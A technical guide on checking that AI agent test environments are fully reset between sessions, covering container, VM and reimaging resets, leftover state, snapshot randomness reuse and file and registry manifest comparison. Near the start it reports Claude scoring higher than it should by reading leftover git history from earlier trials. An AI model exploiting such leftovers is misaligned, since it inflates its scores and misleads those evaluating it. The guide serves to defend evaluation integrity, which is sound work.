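# Verifying that an AI agent's environment was fully reset between sessions

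## What a reset restores and what can survive it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, click through a desktop or call online services until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Developers who train or test agents run them repeatedly on the same computer or on copies of it. Between runs, they reset the computer, meaning they try to return it to a known starting state.

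A reset sometimes misses information that helps the next agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, reports that Claude did better than it should have on some internal tests because it looked through git history left over from earlier trials. Git, which most software projects use to keep past versions, stores them in a hidden folder beside the code. A script can therefore restore every visible source file to its original text while leaving the earlier attempts readable with a single command. The guide doesn't give the number of affected tasks or the size of the advantage, so the case is evidence that this happens but gives little indication of how often.

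### Sessions, environments and the reasons for resetting

A session is one run of an agent on a task, from start to stop, also called a trial, attempt, episode or rollout. The environment is everything the agent can read or change during the session, including services outside the machine. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes local files, running processes and the state held by external services. The baseline is the recorded state in which every session should start, and a reset is the procedure meant to return the environment to it. Residual state is any change from an earlier session that survives the reset and can affect a later one.

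One reason to reset is to make repeated runs of a task independent, which the usual calculations require. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which should pass three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. If the second and third trials can copy a successful first one, then in the extreme case all three succeed whenever the first does, and the figure rises to 75% although the agent is no better. Shared state can also lower scores, since leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for comparing agents, warns that uncontrolled reuse can make results depend on the order of the tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks benchmark builders to clear all old data and state before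 each new task.

The other reason is that, without a reset, damage accumulates from one session to the next. Guo and colleagues note that agents delete files that somebody needed, install the wrong packages and write bad records to databases.

An experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026) suggests that state outside the code repository can affect whether a coding agent succeeds. The task depended on a small database stored outside the repository. The experimenters froze the machine partway through and handed the unfinished job to a new agent with a fixed limit of 200,000 tokens. The new agent solved the task in none of five runs from the original state, none of five with only the earlier agent's code changes, and four of five with the whole machine restored, including the database. Comparing only the code would not have revealed any difference between the last two starting points.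 Five runs per condition is a small sample, and the carry-over here was intended, whereas an evaluator would want to prevent it.

### Four ways to reset

Deleting and recreating a container is the cheapest of the common methods. A container is a group of processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel but has its own view of the filesystem. The operator stops the container, which ends its processes, then removes it and starts a new one from the same image. Docker's *Storage*, a documentation page, explains why this works: the image consists of read-only layers, and by default everything the session writes goes into one writable layer on top, which disappears with the container. (Restarting the old container keeps that layer, so a restart is a much weaker operation.)

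Docker volumes survive a reset because Docker keeps them on the host, outside the container's life cycle. Changes to bind mounts, which are host folders that appear inside the container, also survive. Several containers can mount one volume at the same time, according to Docker's documentation, so a parallel session may alter the volume between the reset and the next start.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, disks and memory, which a program called a hypervisor runs on real hardware. Operators reset it by reverting to a snapshot, a saved copy of its disk and sometimes of its memory. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a project that trains agents on specialised software, does this with the hypervisor QEMU:

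1. To save a state, the controller pauses the machine and writes its runtime state to a file. The disk image is preserved as a base, and later writes go to a separate overlay file.
2. To return to that state, the controller terminates the running machine, closes its control connection and discards the overlay.
3. It then loads the saved runtime state together with the preserved disk image.

A disk-only revert leaves out the saved memory and boots the machine afresh.

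VMware lets an administrator exclude a virtual disk from snapshots, for instance so that a disk of documents keeps its changes after a revert. Broadcom's support article *Reverting a Memory Snapshot Fails with Resuming virtual disk failed error* explains that if such a disk has changed since the snapshot, a revert that includes memory fails because the saved memory no longer matches the disk. A disk-only revert succeeds, so the operator gets a success message even though the excluded disk still holds all its changes.

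Attached hardware can also complicate a reset. VMware's documentation for vSphere 6.5, an old release, rules out snapshots for machines that control a physical PCI device directly, which is one way to give a virtual machine a GPU. Even simulated hardware can cause problems, and *OS-Wizard* runs without a virtual display adapter because graphics state did not restore reliably.

Reinstalling from an image is a deeper reset. The operator overwrites the system disk with the golden image, the approved stored copy, then reboots and runs any setup scripts. Replacing the root disk of a cloud machine does much the same, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the data on all other disks, the network interfaces and addresses, and the access policies. The machine also stays on the same physical host. Firmware is a further concern on servers that customers rent whole, because researchers have seen a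 firmware change survive a server's handover from one customer to another.

Cleaning up in place leaves the machine running while a script ends the session's processes, deletes the working folder, restores some configuration files and empties the test database. Anything the script doesn't cover stays. *DeltaBox* (2026) adds that undoing only the file edits leaves running processes inconsistent with the files. For example, a server may keep using a setting that is no longer in its configuration file. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares what common tools capture. Git captures no processes and only part of the filesystem, missing untracked files and installed packages. A snapshot of a container's writable layer captures files but not processes, while a process checkpoint captures processes but not files.

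*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of in-place cleanup that keeps applications running and gives each environment its own private state. The system sorts that state into authoritative (databases, user files), derived (caches, search indexes) and ephemeral (display resources, temporary connections). A reset holds back new requests, waits for running work to finish, builds a clean copy from a read-only base and switches to it in one step. The system completed up to 6.2 times as many sessions in a given time as ordinary Docker containers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that its isolation depends on having covered every resource that the task can change.

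Speed is also why operators accept much rougher cleanups. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents on cloud-hosted Android phones, where a complete reset, such as rewriting the system image, takes several minutes. If a session and a reset each took five minutes, every phone would spend half its time resetting. So after each session their system only returns the phone to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard may persist. No local reset can remove social media posts. Beechey and colleagues defend the leftover state as useful practice for messy real-world conditions, and they end some tasks with a phase in which the agent cleans up after itself. They also apply periodic hard resets, because accumulated state could otherwise make a finite set of tasks trivial. This compromise is reasonable for training but would be hard to defend for a benchmark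 score, since the leftover state may already contain part of the answer.

Sometimes no reset takes place. With the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a new run reuses a live sandbox if the developer passes one in, and otherwise resumes from saved session state if there is any. The runner creates a fresh sandbox only when it has neither.

### Where state can live

The survivors in these cases sit in different places, and an operator needs a list of the places before deciding what to check.

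- Files on the system disk, including hidden folders, installed packages and local caches.
- The registry, the database in which Windows keeps settings for itself and for installed programs.
- Memory and processes. A reboot clears them, while an in-place cleanup may not.
- Mounted volumes, meaning storage that appears as an ordinary folder but lives outside the system disk.
- Firmware, the code and settings stored in chips on the mainboard and in devices. Rewriting the disk does not touch it.
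- Device memory, above all that of GPUs. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU programs, which failed to clear the correct answers from GPU memory, where an agent's program could read them. The benchmark itself had put them there, but an earlier session's data could linger in the same way.
- Shared services such as package caches, databases and job queues. In the business versions of the product in OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, all users with access to an environment share its cache.
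- External accounts on sites that the operator does not run. AISI's *Incident Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in August 2026, records that later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on a public site.

An agent's own notes can also survive a reset, wherever the surrounding software stores them. *AlphaDiana* has separate controls for resetting files and retaining memory, which is sensible because a developer may want an agent to remember earlier sessions. In that case, the operator should record the retained notes as part of the baseline.

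A session can request a change that a service carries out after the session has ended, or even after the reset. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, reproduced this with fixed tool calls and a local test service. Run A scheduled a write with a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, and run B then started with fresh task files but the same service. A's write changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which is every pair with a delay above zero. When the reset first waited for the write to finish, then restored the service's value and checked it, the count fell to 0 of 200. Because the delays were deliberate, these results show how the problem can occur but not how often it occurs in real benchmarks. A reset should therefore wait for pending work to finish, or confirm that it is cancelled, before restoring anything.

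### Agent reach, reset scope and check scope

Three sets make all this precise. Agent reach, *A*, is the set of state components the agent can change. Reset scope, *R*, is the set the reset restores. Check scope, *C*, is the set the verification inspects.

A reset is full if every component in *A* that can affect a later session is back at the baseline, or at an equivalent that the operator accepted in advance. It can fall short in two ways. In an execution failure, the reset does not restore something within *R*, for example because a script crashes halfway. In a scope failure, the reset works as designed, but state in *A* that lies outside *R* survives. A check whose *C* lies within *R* can catch only execution failures.

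The definition allows *R* to omit some of *A*. A log that the agent can write to may keep its entries if no later session can read or depend on the log. When a reset falls short, an operator can widen *R* or shrink *A*, for example by mounting a volume read-only.

The definition does require someone to have written *R* down, and many have not. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents of ten agent-testing protocols. The documents for eight stated explicitly what was reset or deliberately kept. Only three protocols had explicit evidence for treating runs as separate. The documents for the other seven described a reset or fresh set-up without fully stating which resources it covered or how anyone verified it. One reviewer did the coding, the ten were not a random sample, and private practice may be better than the public documents suggest.

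In one example, a coding agent has administrator rights in a Linux virtual machine. The machine has a mounted volume for datasets and build output, and direct control of a GPU. Over the network it can reach only a package cache, which it shares with other machines. After each session the operator shuts the machine down, discards the disk overlay and boots from the golden image with a new overlay. The Windows variant differs only in the operating system, which includes the registry.

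| Component | In *A*? | In *R*? |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the system disk | Yes | Yes |
| Registry (Windows variant) | Yes | Yes, since Windows stores it in files on the system disk |
| Memory and processes | Yes | Yes, the shutdown ends them |
| Boot settings in the virtual firmware | Yes, with administrator rights | Only if the operator also replaces the file that holds them |
| Mounted volume | Yes | No |
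| GPU memory | Yes | Not by the disk reset; it depends on how the host handles the device |
| Shared package cache | Yes, a request for a missing package can add an entry | No |
| External accounts | No, the network blocks them | No |

The reset does not restore the volume or the cache, and it may not restore the GPU or the boot settings. Even a thorough comparison of the system disk with the golden image would not reveal any of these four gaps.

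On Windows, *R* also depends on which reset the provider chooses, and the provider can change that choice. According to a Microsoft notice of June 2026 that Pupuweb (2026) reposted, signing out of a shared Windows 365 Flex machine used to remove only the user's own folder. This also removed the per-user part of the registry, which Windows keeps in that folder, but the machine-wide part, installed programs and other system changes stayed for the next person. From early July 2026, signing out returns the whole machine to a snapshot, which Microsoft refreshes periodically. Microsoft lists the persistence of its Cloud PCs for Agents, which several agents share, as "Reset after use", but an operator who relies on that entry still has to find out what *R* contains.

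## When a restored environment counts as the same as the baseline

Most full resets return the environment to a state that differs from the baseline but is accepted as equivalent. A computer that has just booted already differs from its stored image because it has written log lines, updated timestamps and perhaps generated new keys. Before making any comparison, the operator has to decide which differences are acceptable, and that depends on which of three standards applies.

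### Three standards of sameness

The strictest standard is bit-for-bit identity. Reproducible Builds, a project that helps outsiders check that a program comes from its published source code, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". This standard covers only the artifacts someone has specified, which may not include a mounted volume. It works well for a stored image, which nothing is writing to, but a running machine stops meeting it within seconds.

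Task equivalence is a looser standard, which a restored environment meets if the remaining differences cannot change what the agent can do or how the evaluator scores it. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can recover from mistakes, uses a version of this standard. It restores the environment to the moment just after an error, then checks recorded tool outputs, database values and state hashes. The model may act only once these checks pass.

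*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates containers for training coding agents and can reuse the containers that grade the agents' code. Git's own clean-up commands don't restore the whole environment, so the service keeps a record of what graders had changed in practice: the code repository, installed packages, system and home directories, environment settings, time zone and processes. After each grading, it either restores all of these or deletes the container. Changes outside the record go unnoticed. As backstops, the service uses each container at most eight times and retires any that produces a verdict contradicting an earlier one.

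Task equivalence also depends on conditions that a file comparison would miss. The Amazon team ran 500 reference solutions to programming tasks under several set-ups, and 15 received different verdicts in different set-ups. For 11 of those, the verdict changed when the network blocked outgoing traffic. Sandman therefore tests network access, processor and memory limits, user identity and time zone from inside the container before grading.

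The third standard is that nothing about the earlier session can reach the later one. Suppose *x* and *x′* are any two things that the earlier agent might have done, and *o* is anything that the later agent might observe. With the later agent and its task held fixed, the standard requires

P(*o* | *x*) = P(*o* | *x′*).

Casheekar and Tangirala describe a closely related condition, cross-unit separation, under which one run must not be able to change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome. Two runs may still resemble each other for other reasons, such as using the same model.

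An environment can meet the second standard and fail the third. For example, every source file can be correct while leftover git history, as in Anthropic's tests, exposes the earlier attempts. An environment can also meet the third standard but fail the second if the reset always installs an outdated package. Nothing carries over from the earlier session, but every agent faces a different task from the intended one.

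### Four hard cases

| Difference after the reset | Identical bit for bit? | Equivalent for the task? | Free of carry-over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed timestamp | No | Usually | Only if the earlier session did not influence it |
| New log line | No | Yes, unless the task involves the log | Only if the earlier session did not influence it |
| Rotated key | No | Yes, if the services accept the new key | Yes, if the old key no longer works |
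| Rebuilt search index | Often not | Yes, if the same searches give the same results | Yes, if the reset built it from restored data |

Timestamps can differ even between two images built from the same recipe. Docker's build tool has an option that sets the file timestamps inside an image to a fixed value, but it is off by default because rewriting the layers adds work, according to documentation hosted by Reproducible Builds. The difference is harmless for most tasks, but some build programs, such as Make, use modification times to decide what to recompile, so a wrong timestamp can make them skip a file that has changed. Rebuilding an image can also bring in newer packages, since the standard Debian installer does not go back to the versions of a past date by itself, and an operator who assumes that every mismatch is only a timestamp difference could miss these package changes.

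Where a log line came from matters more than whether it changed. A line recording the latest boot comes only from the reset, but a line containing the earlier agent's commands lets the next agent read them. The file's hash will differ from the baseline in both cases, so the operator has to look at the contents.

An exact match with the baseline can be worse than a difference, as with the rotated key. An earlier session may have copied the old key to a place that the reset doesn't touch, and Casheekar and Tangirala list credentials among the routes by which one run can affect another. That route stays open if the reset restores the old key. The operator can close it by replacing the key and revoking the old one at the service that accepts it.

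CUA-Sandbox, Yan and colleagues' shared-runtime system, may rebuild search indexes when that takes fewer resources than copying them. Two indexes of the same data can store their entries in a different order, so it makes more sense to compare search results than files. If the reset script rebuilds the index before it restores the database, searches will still return the earlier session's records even though the database itself passes every check.

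### State that must not come back unchanged

Random numbers are a more serious case than keys, because much software depends on them and nothing looks wrong when they repeat. A program typically produces them from an internal state in memory, which it fills from unpredictable events such as mouse movements. A snapshot that includes memory captures this state, so restoring the snapshot twice can make the program produce the same "random" numbers twice.

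Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that restoring a virtual machine snapshot can make real software reuse secrets. They tested TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, under VMware and VirtualBox. In the browser test, they took a snapshot with the browser open, restored it and visited one server, then restored it again and visited another. Both servers recorded the secret from which the browser derived its encryption keys. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. Chrome on Linux did the same if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. Anyone who controlled one of the servers could then have decrypted the browser's traffic with the other.

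The damage was greater on the server side, where repeated randomness exposed the private key with which an Apache web server proved its identity. The server used a signature scheme called DSA. To sign a message with hash *h*, DSA picks a fresh random number *k* and publishes two values, *r*, which depends only on *k* and public constants, and

*s* = (*h* + *xr*) / *k*,

where *x* is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a public prime. If the server signs two different messages with the same *k*, subtracting one equation from the other removes *x* and gives

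*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then *x* = (*ks*₁ − *h*₁) / *r*.

Everything needed to compute *k*, and from it *x*, is visible to whoever sees the two signatures and knows the messages.

Ristenpart and Yilek restored the server five times in each configuration and counted how many of the ten possible pairs of restores shared signing randomness. Under VirtualBox, all ten pairs shared it, even though the server was set to correct its clock after a restore, which should have changed the randomness. The server often began answering connections before it had corrected its clock. Under VMware with clock correction, no pairs shared randomness when the host computer had stayed on between trials, and three did when they restarted the host before each trial.

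They tested only full snapshots, which include memory, and did not expect these particular flaws to carry over to disk-only snapshots, where programs start afresh. An operator who boots from a golden image is therefore less exposed than one who resumes saved memory. Having programs ask the operating system for fresh randomness isn't enough, because a full snapshot rewinds the operating system's generator too. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) documents cases in which the Linux generator produced exactly the same bits each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot.

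Even without an attacker, a perfect local restore can itself carry results from one session into another. Programs often attach a random identifier to a request so that a service can recognise an accidental repeat and carry out the request only once. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) lists these identifiers among the things that duplicated memory can break. If two sessions start from the same snapshot and produce the same identifier, a shared service could mistake the second session's request for a repeat and return the first session's result.

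The usual remedy is a generation identifier, a 128-bit random number that the hypervisor shows to the virtual machine. Microsoft introduced it with the 2012 version of its Hyper-V hypervisor. Under the current specification, UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the number changes when someone clones the machine or restores it from a snapshot or backup. It stays the same through a pause, a reboot or an uninterrupted move to another host. When the number changes, the software inside should refresh its random-number generators, replace identifiers meant to be unique and discard cached state. The Linux kernel refreshes its own random-number generator when this happens. FreeBSD does too, according to its manual page *vmgenc* (2026).

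The remedy is incomplete. Chalios (2022), an engineer at AWS, pointed out that refreshing the Linux kernel's random number generator leaves all other generators and identifiers identical across clones. The slides for *#snapsafety*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk, describe the notification as "slightly racy", meaning that a program may draw a number before the refresh. The notification also doesn't help with a value that a program generated before the snapshot and uses only afterwards. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes a Linux counter that would let the controlling software wait until every subscribed program has acknowledged the restore before sending work.

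The browsers in the 2010 experiments are long obsolete, but the problem remains. AWS has a service that starts small virtual machines from a saved state. Its documentation, *Working with snapshots*, warns that every machine restored from a snapshot shares any identifier, secret or random seed created before the snapshot. AWS advises developers to create these values after the machine starts and to reconnect to the network where necessary. It also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

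The operator can also check the generation identifier. If the hypervisor follows the specification and the identifier hasn't changed after a supposed revert, the machine probably just rebooted. A changed identifier indicates a restore or clone, but the operator can't tell from it which snapshot the hypervisor used or which disks the snapshot left out.

For some items, the baseline record should carry the rule "must differ". For example, a machine's login key would pass the check only if it differed from the baseline key and from the key used in every earlier session. Some records must also survive a restore. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an approval already used or a request already sent, so the surrounding software has to keep a record of both.

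### When a write lands after the check

A comparison describes the environment at one moment, and work still in progress can change it a moment later. On the machine itself, the operator can prevent this by making sure that everything has stopped. *TenonAgent* (2026) removes sandboxes between an agent's actions and rebuilds them later. It removes a sandbox only after the latest action and every process it started have ended and their outcomes have been recorded. If a task needs a server running in the background, the controller keeps the sandbox. Files and memory also have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* notes that if only a process's memory is restored, the process will be working on files that have changed since that memory was saved.

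Work on other machines is harder to stop, and giving up on a request doesn't necessarily cancel it. In a stress test of Amazon's set-up, 5,904 containers remained until a final clean-up because the cluster could still create a container after the program that requested it had given up and stopped its own clean-up. Sandman now follows such requests to completion and repeats each deletion until the cluster confirms it.

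In the replay experiment by Casheekar and Tangirala, run B began by setting the service to its own starting value. Run A's delayed write still changed run B's result in 150 of 200 pairs because it arrived after that step.

In the 50 pairs without a delay, A's write finished first and B's starting value overwrote it. With a delay of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, B set the correct value first and then A's write replaced it. A check between the two writes would have confirmed the correct value.

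Verified reset and separate namespaces both brought the count down to 0 of 200. Verified reset meant waiting for A's write before restoring and checking the value. With separate namespaces, the service stored each run's value under its own key.

The count was also zero when A requested no write and when B ran before A, which confirms that A's late write was the cause. The delays were introduced deliberately, so the counts are not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

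The two successful policies meet different standards. Verified reset returns the shared value to the baseline. Separate namespaces leave A's write in place, but B never reads the key A wrote to. This prevents carry-over between fixed tool calls, but a real agent might be able to look up other keys. Casheekar and Tangirala add that credentials and every other relevant resource also need isolating.

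The late write also distorted the first run's score. Immediate scoring recorded none of the 150 delayed writes as successes, while scoring after they finished recorded all 150. Cancelling the writes also solved the problem, but only because the experimenters confirmed that none could still take effect.

To keep track of such cases, Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record. Whenever an action starts something that may outlast the session, the evaluator notes which system is responsible, an identifier for looking it up (such as a job number), its current status and how a later run might encounter it. "Cancellation requested" and "cancelled" are separate statuses. The operator can query each open entry before restoring anything. The record is only as complete as the monitoring behind it, and they caution that an empty record does not prove that nothing is pending.

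### How CUA-Sandbox waits before it switches

CUA-Sandbox makes the waiting part of the reset. Yan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two environments, A and B, that share a web server but have separate shopping carts. The agent in A has added a product to its cart, and A now needs to be reset while B keeps running.

1. **Freeze the route.** The controller stops admitting new requests to A.
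2. **Drain pending work.** It waits for A's current requests and background tasks to finish, including any cart update still on its way to the database.
3. **Stage a clean successor.** It prepares a fresh database branch, login session and cache area for A. The old state remains the current version in the meantime.
4. **Check readiness.** Every component of the new version has to be complete and ready for use.
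5. **Publish.** The controller switches A to the new version in one step. From then on it rejects any delayed request that still carries the old version number.

Yan and colleagues compared this procedure with immediate switching in 100 stress-test trials of each. In every trial, immediate switching mixed components from two versions and took effect while requests were still in progress. The full procedure did neither in any trial, and it rejected all 100 requests that arrived during the freeze. This is good evidence that the order of the steps matters. The trials do not cover the variety of changes that agents make over long sessions, and Yan and colleagues call for broader tests that do.

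If a transition fails, the previous version stays in place. This prevents a half-reset environment but leaves the old cart there, so the operator should confirm that the version number has gone up before starting the next session. Passing the readiness check is also weaker evidence of a reset than it may seem. In one reported measurement, the check included four web requests that all returned the standard success code, which a server can return whether the cart is full or empty.

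Draining also covers only work that the system can trace to an environment. If CUA-Sandbox cannot track or stop a component's background activity, it gives that component its own private copy. Desktop programs need particular care because an open document can keep the earlier session's text in memory after the file on disk has been restored.

### Testing a restored checkpoint

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents that operate graphical interfaces. It restores environments from saved points in the middle of a task so that agents don't have to repeat steps they have already mastered. The system uses CRIU to save running Linux processes and the container manager Podman to save the container's file changes. The checkpoint includes the browser's memory, which a screenshot or the browser's own storage would not fully capture.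 On restoration, the system deliberately departs from the saved state by closing existing network connections so that each copy can open new ones.

After a restore, the system checks that the backend responds and that it can take a screenshot. Consistency tests also compare what can be observed on the interface, and how the evaluator scores the task, before and after the restore.

These tests check for task equivalence and would miss some differences. For example, two copies restored from one checkpoint could draw the same random numbers and still look correct on screen. A virtual machine's generation identifier would not help, because restoring a container inside the machine does not change it.

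External services add another uncertainty. *SecondChance* warns that replaying a recorded run can diverge at a command that depends on the network, and it treats any outcome that depends on the divergence as unverified. Chai and colleagues write that their own tests help find observable failures but "do not constitute proof of complete state equivalence". They add that the tests do not guarantee that a restored environment will behave identically from then on if external services or delayed events are involved.

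## Comparing files and registry entries with the baseline

Chai and colleagues test a restored environment through its interface, so their tests would miss a leftover file that never appears on the screen. A direct way to find such a file is to list everything on the disk after the reset and compare that list with one from the baseline.

### How a manifest comparison works

A manifest is a list of files or registry entries with their attributes and hashes. The comparison takes four steps:

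1. A program starts at the top folder of the baseline and visits every folder below it. For each entry, it records the path, the type (file, folder or link), the size, the owner, the permissions and a hash of the contents.
2. The operator stores this manifest, *M*₀, somewhere the agent cannot write.
3. After a reset, the same program makes a second manifest, *M*₁.
4. The program compares the two. If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the sets of paths in the manifests, the added entries are those in *P*₁ but not *P*₀, and the removed entries are those in *P*₀ but not *P*₁. The changed entries are the paths *p* in both sets for which *M*₀(*p*) ≠ *M*₁(*p*).

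A renamed file turns up twice, once as removed and once as added, with the same hash both times.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. It should also be infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. A manifest can therefore store each file's hash instead of a full copy. The operator can tell from a mismatch that a file changed, but needs a copy of the baseline to see how.

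The method became widespread with Tripwire, a program for Unix computers that Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released in November 1992. Administrators already kept checklists of file sizes, modification times and owners. But *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) points out that someone with administrator rights can change a file's contents without altering any of these.

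They also measured how often simpler checksums fail. Among 254,686 files from seven computers, they counted 24,375 collisions (different files with the same result) for a 16-bit checksum, five for a 32-bit checksum and none for any of three 128-bit hashes. The 32-bit and 128-bit results are roughly what chance predicts. If an *n*-bit function spreads *N* files evenly over its possible results, the expected number of colliding pairs is about *N*²/2ⁿ⁺¹. For these files, that is 7.6 at 32 bits and 10⁻²⁸ at 128 bits.

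A reset check compares each file only with its own earlier version, so even a 32-bit checksum would miss an accidental change about once in four billion cases. But it offers little protection against a changed file deliberately made to have the same checksum. On a workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford could find a match for the Unix login program's 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds and for its 32-bit checksum in four hours. Tripwire's default hashes included MD5, and researchers have since learned to construct pairs of files with the same MD5 hash, so a new manifest should use SHA-256 or an equally strong hash.

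### A small example

The files below are invented, and the table gives only the first four characters of each hash. The three-digit number is the Unix code for permissions. A code of 644 lets only the owner change a file, while 777 lets everyone change it. Each manifest has six lines.

| Path | Baseline | After the reset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| /etc/app.conf | File, 212 bytes, root, 644, 9c1e | File, 212 bytes, root, 644, d3b0 | Changed |
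| /home/agent | Folder, agent, 755 | Folder, agent, 755 | Same |
| /home/agent/notes.txt | Absent | File, 96 bytes, agent, 644, 58aa | Added |
| /home/agent/task.py | File, 1,840 bytes, agent, 644, 4be7 | File, 1,840 bytes, agent, 644, 4be7 | Same |
| /usr/bin/tool | File, 88,312 bytes, root, 755, e02a | File, 88,312 bytes, root, 777, e02a | Changed |
| /var/cache/index.db | File, 40,960 bytes, agent, 600, c85f | Absent | Removed |
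| /var/log/boot.log | File, 5,120 bytes, root, 640, 71d3 | File, 5,344 bytes, root, 640, a9f4 | Changed |

Both manifests have the same number of lines, so counting the files would not have revealed a problem. The configuration file changed but kept its size, perhaps because one digit of a port number is different, so only its hash shows the change. The tool has the right contents but the wrong permissions, which a list of hashes alone would not have shown. The notes file is the most worrying entry because the next agent could read it. The boot log probably changed because the machine booted, but the operator has to look at the new lines to be sure.

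The example leaves out modification times because many resets change them on every file, though they can still help show when something happened. Some programs skip the hash when a file's size and modification time both match the baseline. This saves a lot of reading but relies on the attributes that Tripwire's hashes were meant to supplement.

A difference from the baseline doesn't show what caused it. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes administrators who found hundreds of changed program files, then learned that a colleague had changed them without telling anyone. Tripwire also helped one administrator discover a failing disk, and it exposed at least seven real intrusions. For an operator who resets agent environments, the innocent explanation is often that someone updated the golden image and forgot to make a new manifest.

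The baseline can be wrong. Kim and Spafford found that administrators rarely reinstalled a system before making the first manifest. They usually picked a machine they believed to be clean, and at one site this "safe baseline" turned out to be the first machine the intruders had attacked. Later comparisons with such a manifest would not reveal the changes the intruders had already made. An operator can avoid this mistake by making the baseline manifest from a newly built image that no agent has used.

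### Comparing the Windows registry

On Windows, the baseline needs to cover the registry as well as a file manifest, because programs keep many of their settings in the registry. The registry is a tree of keys, which work like folders. A key can contain other keys as well as values, and each value has a name, a type (such as text or number) and some data. Windows stores the tree in several files called hives. The file C:\Windows\System32\config\SYSTEM holds settings for drivers and services, and NTUSER.DAT in each user's folder holds that user's settings.

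An agent can change the registry without opening it. Installing a program typically adds entries for uninstalling it and for the file types it opens. Changing an option in a menu may rewrite a value, and opening a document may add its name to a list of recent files. Suppose a text editor's first recent-file value is empty in the baseline but contains C:\work\answers.txt after a reset. Even if the reset deleted the file, the next agent can still see its name in the editor's menu.

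Entries that start programs automatically deserve the closest attention because one session can use them to run software in the next. Ordinary software uses these entries all the time. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) reports that all 30 malicious programs studied also used at least one of them.

The usual approach is to export the registry as text before and after, with each key's path followed by its values. Hashing the hive files would not help much, since Windows writes to them during every boot. Reading each export into a table that maps a key's path and a value's name to the value's type and data works better than a line-by-line comparison, which is fragile because long values run over several lines. The operator can then compute added, removed and changed entries exactly as for files. The table also needs a row for each empty key,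 since some programs check only whether a key exists.

Windows records a last-write time for every registry key, but not for individual values. If a key's contents match the baseline but its last-write time is later than it should be after a reset, something may have changed the key and then changed it back. The standard export format omits these times, so comparing them requires a program that reads them separately.

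An export can also be incomplete. Windows normally loads a user's hive only while that user is logged in, so an export from one account can miss other users' settings. Wang and colleagues describe entries that would be missing from an export because the standard registry tools can't read their names. To find them, they copied the hive files and read them directly. On one machine, this revealed corrupted data in an auto-start entry that the registry editor did not display. The corruption was harmless, so the two methods can give different results without deliberate tampering.

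### Noise and ignore lists

Even a clean boot changes much more than logs and timestamps. A Linux machine renews its network address and saves a new random seed. Windows updates the files it uses to speed up program launches and recreates the registry branch that describes the hardware. Kim and Spafford found that files changed "for many unforeseen reasons" even on systems that administrators thought were static. They considered a daily report of three hundred lines per machine self-defeating because nobody would read it.

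Operators can find most of this noise by experiment:

1. Boot the golden image many times without running an agent. Wait the same length of time after each boot, then make a manifest.
2. List every entry that differs between any two of these manifests.
3. Find out what causes each difference, and write the narrowest rule that allows it.
4. Repeat the procedure whenever the image changes.

The number of boots matters because some changes happen only occasionally. If an entry changes in a fraction *p* of boots, independently each time, the probability that it changes in none of *n* boots is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A change that happens in one boot out of twenty has a 36% chance of not appearing in twenty boots, and it takes about sixty boots to bring that chance below 5%. Changes made by a weekly update job will not show up in any number of boots on the same afternoon unless the operator also moves the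 clock forward.

The list should come only from clean boots. Residual state can also appear after every session for a month, so recurrence alone doesn't justify adding an entry.

The check also misses any residual state in the paths it ignores. Tripwire's sample configuration, for example, records the folder /var/tmp but nothing inside it. That was sensible for finding intruders, since users constantly create temporary files there, but it is a poor choice for a reset check. Agents also put their working files in temporary folders, and Unix systems often keep the contents of /var/tmp through a reboot.

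Docker's diff command also has a small ignore list. An automated test from Docker requires that four files never appear in the command's output, including /etc/hosts and /etc/resolv.conf, which control how the container finds other machines by name. Docker sets these files up itself, so it made sense to hide them from users who wanted to see only their own changes. But an operator who relies on the command would not learn that a session had redirected a package server's name to a different address.

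A comparison that ignores only the expected changes to a file misses less than one that skips the file entirely. Tripwire has a selection mask for each file that specifies which attributes to compare. Its template for growing logs allows the contents to change and the size to increase, but still reports a new owner, new permissions or a log that has become shorter. An operator can also require the new log to begin with the exact text of the baseline log and every added line to match a known boot message. A line containing the earlier agent's commands would fail that test.

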